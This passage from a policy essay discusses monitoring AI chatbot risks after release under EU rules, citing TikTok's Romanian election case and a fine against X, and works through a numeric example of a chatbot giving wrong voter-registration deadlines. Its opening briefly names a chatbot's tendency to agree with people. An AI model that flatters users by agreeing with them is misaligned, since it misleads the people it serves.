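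AI developers could easily repeat this pattern. Writing about malicious users is more comfortable than writing about a chatbot's tendency to agree with people, and listing safeguards is easier than measuring their effect.

A regulator's check on a company's risk assessment can come after the harm has occurred, as it did in Romania. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had expected to do well, won the first round of the presidential election after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. The constitutional court annulled the vote. The European Commission then opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risks to elections. TikTok's legal duty to assess those risks gave the Commission grounds to act.

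Access for researchers has also been slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, two years after opening the case. Chatbots are harder for researchers to study, because conversations with them are private, whereas most posts on X are public. A similar law for AI would need to let approved researchers query a tool like Clio and receive only totals. They could then check a developer's rates without reading anyone's conversations.

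### Reopening the assessment

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, monitoring results can require a provider to look at a risk more closely or repeat the full assessment. Measure 1.3 requires the provider to review its whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if serious incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable. Those incidents can involve a similar model, including a competitor's.

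Suppose two million people in a European country ask a chatbot for the deadline to register to vote. Before release, the assessor estimated that 0.1% of the answers would give a date that was too late, and that a tenth of the people who received those answers would miss the deadline. That makes 2,000 wrong answers and 200 lost votes. A month before the deadline, an analysis of conversations puts the error rate at 0.4%.

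The assessor should now expect 8,000 wrong answers and 800 lost votes. Only the error rate has changed, because the analysis contains no evidence about what share of people given a wrong date rely on it. The assessor should leave that share at a tenth until someone asks the users or the election office. The 8,000 wrong answers already reflect the increase in the error rate, so raising the share in response would count that increase twice.

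The analyst should first report the error to the person who approved the release and can restrict it. If only the engineers hear about the error, they may fix it without anyone correcting the estimate. The election office needs to know the same day so that it can publicise the right date. Other developers should hear too, since their models may have learned the wrong date from the same web page. The AI Office should receive the new estimate, and an updated report if the original justification no longer holds.

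The developer can correct the answer within hours and send everyone who asks to the official website. It can also message the users who received a wrong date while they still have time to register. A week later, the analyst should repeat the measurement with the same method. If the error rate has not fallen, the developer can stop the chatbot from answering questions about deadlines, and any limit it announced in advance also applies. Withdrawing or recalling the model would be excessive, because a message to the affected users can correct the mistake.

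Monitoring can also show that an estimate was too high. If the analysis had found an error rate of 0.02%, the assessor should have lowered the forecast to 40 lost votes, and the developer could have moved staff to a more serious problem. The assessor should record downward corrections as carefully as upward ones, because otherwise the next safety margin will be based only on estimates that were too low.
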